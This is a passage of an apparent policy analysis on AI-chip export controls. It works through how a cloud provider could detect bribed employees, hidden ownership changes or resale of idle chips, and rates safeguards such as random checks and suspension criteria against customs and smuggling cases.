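| An outsider bribes an employee | Jobs that don't belong to any project | The firm's managers | The employee may be the person who checks the jobs |
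| The firm resells its idle chips | New users, nearly full use and extra income | The provider and the firm's accountants | It looks like growth |

The sale of the firm might not change its computing use, in which case monitoring would not reveal the sale, at least until the new owners started a different kind of work. The provider would have to learn of the sale from a register or a bank, and neither would necessarily reveal a hidden investor. TSA's records of known shippers have a similar weakness.

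If a bribed employee runs an outsider's job on 800 of the firm's idle chips for 30 days, the firm's usage rises by 576,000 chip-hours. At an invented price of $2.50 per chip-hour, the monthly bill would rise from about $4.3 million to $5.8 million, and someone in the finance department would probably ask why. But if the firm pays a fixed fee for all 4,000 chips, the bill would stay the same. The provider would see use rise from 60 to 80 percent of capacity, but only the firm's managers would know that no project explained the increase. The provider should ask more than one person at the firm about it, in case one of them took the bribe.

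Resale is easier for the provider to see, but it may be legal, for example if the firm rents its 1,600 idle chips to a university. If the firm instead rented them to a company headquartered in China, they would amount to about 25 million units, twice the threshold in the November rule. The rule covers indirect access and later changes in use, so supplying this customer would require a license even if the original shipment of chips was legal. The provider would have to know who the firm's customers were to tell the two cases apart.

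If the research firm owned the chips and the building, there would be no cloud provider to observe any of the three cases, so an outside inspector or the firm's own records would matter much more.

### How well the evidence supports each safeguard

In the ratings below, "supported" means at least one computing case bears directly on the safeguard. "Analogy only" means the evidence comes from freight or travel.

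| Safeguard | Rating | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Random checks | Analogy only | Random searches caught a SENTRI member and a flight attendant |
| Separating approval from monitoring | Supported | Failures at Rotterdam customs and, allegedly, at Supermicro |
| New vetting after a change of ownership | Untested | No proven case of smugglers taking over a certified firm |
| Responsibility for resale | Analogy only | Rotterdam's records of who may collect each container |
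| Written criteria for suspension | Analogy only | CBP's inconsistent treatment of carriers |

**Random checks** would be most useful without warning, because it takes time to fill warehouses with replica servers, as the group behind Company-1 allegedly did. The 2024 rule gave BIS the right to review records on site on request, but it doesn't mention surprise visits. An inspector would need to test some machines and also compare the login records with the customer list, because working servers in the right building can still serve a prohibited customer remotely.

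**Separating approval from monitoring** has the best support, though most of the evidence shows what goes wrong without it. Gerrit G. could both release a container and vouch for its documents, and Supermicro executives allegedly got compliance holds lifted. Under the November rule, exporters and data centers do much of the checking on the customers who pay them. Regulators could require companies to notify them each time a manager overrules a compliance hold. Nobody has compared companies that separate the two jobs with companies that don't, and in the Thai case the sellers seem to have policed themselves.

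**Vetting customers again after a change of ownership** is a sensible response to a gap that smugglers may not have used yet. The November rule requires companies to look into their customers' direct and indirect owners, which would help if they repeated the check after a customer was sold. BIS also has a rule that would extend its restrictions on listed companies to their affiliates, but it has suspended that rule until January 10, 2027 (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates*, 2026). The suspension matters less for AI chips, because the chip rules already cover buyers whose ultimate parent is headquartered in China. Automatic alerts from company registers would be a cheap start, though they would miss owners who hide behind someone else's name.

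The 2024 cloud proposal would have given US providers some **responsibility for resale**. They would have had to certify their foreign resellers' identity checks every year and report how many foreign customers' accounts remained unverified (Nixon Peabody, 2024). Regulators could have used that number to decide where to look first. A January 2026 rule on chip exports to China makes the recipient responsible for screening out unauthorized remote users, which relies heavily on the recipient's honesty (Federal Register, 2026).

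The trade group i2Coalition has pushed for lighter duties, arguing in *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024) that providers should be able to rely on customers' certifications about AI models when deciding what to report. The false certifications alleged in the Thai case are a reason not to rely on a signature alone. Rotterdam's port system is a better model because it records each transfer of the right to collect a container, though its effect on fraud is unknown. If a verified customer could lose its status over what its own customers did, it would have more reason to find out who they were. Regulators would still have to establish fault before punishing anyone, which CBP has rarely done.

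**Written criteria for suspension** would help both the customer and the regulator. The 2024 rule let BIS revise, suspend or revoke an authorization in whole or in part, but did not specify what conduct would lead to each. BIS has used a similar power to remove three chipmakers' operations in China from its list of validated end users, effective December 31, 2025, according to FR Tracker's *Revocation of Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China*. The published summary mentions no misconduct, so a firm may also lose its status because policy changes.

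Good criteria would count repeated small incidents, which CBP failed to act on in the airline's case. They should also allow steps short of a full cutoff, because stopping a research firm's work over a false alarm could delay it by months. A provider could immediately block new chips and new users while letting known projects continue, then end all access if the firm couldn't explain the suspicious jobs within a few days.
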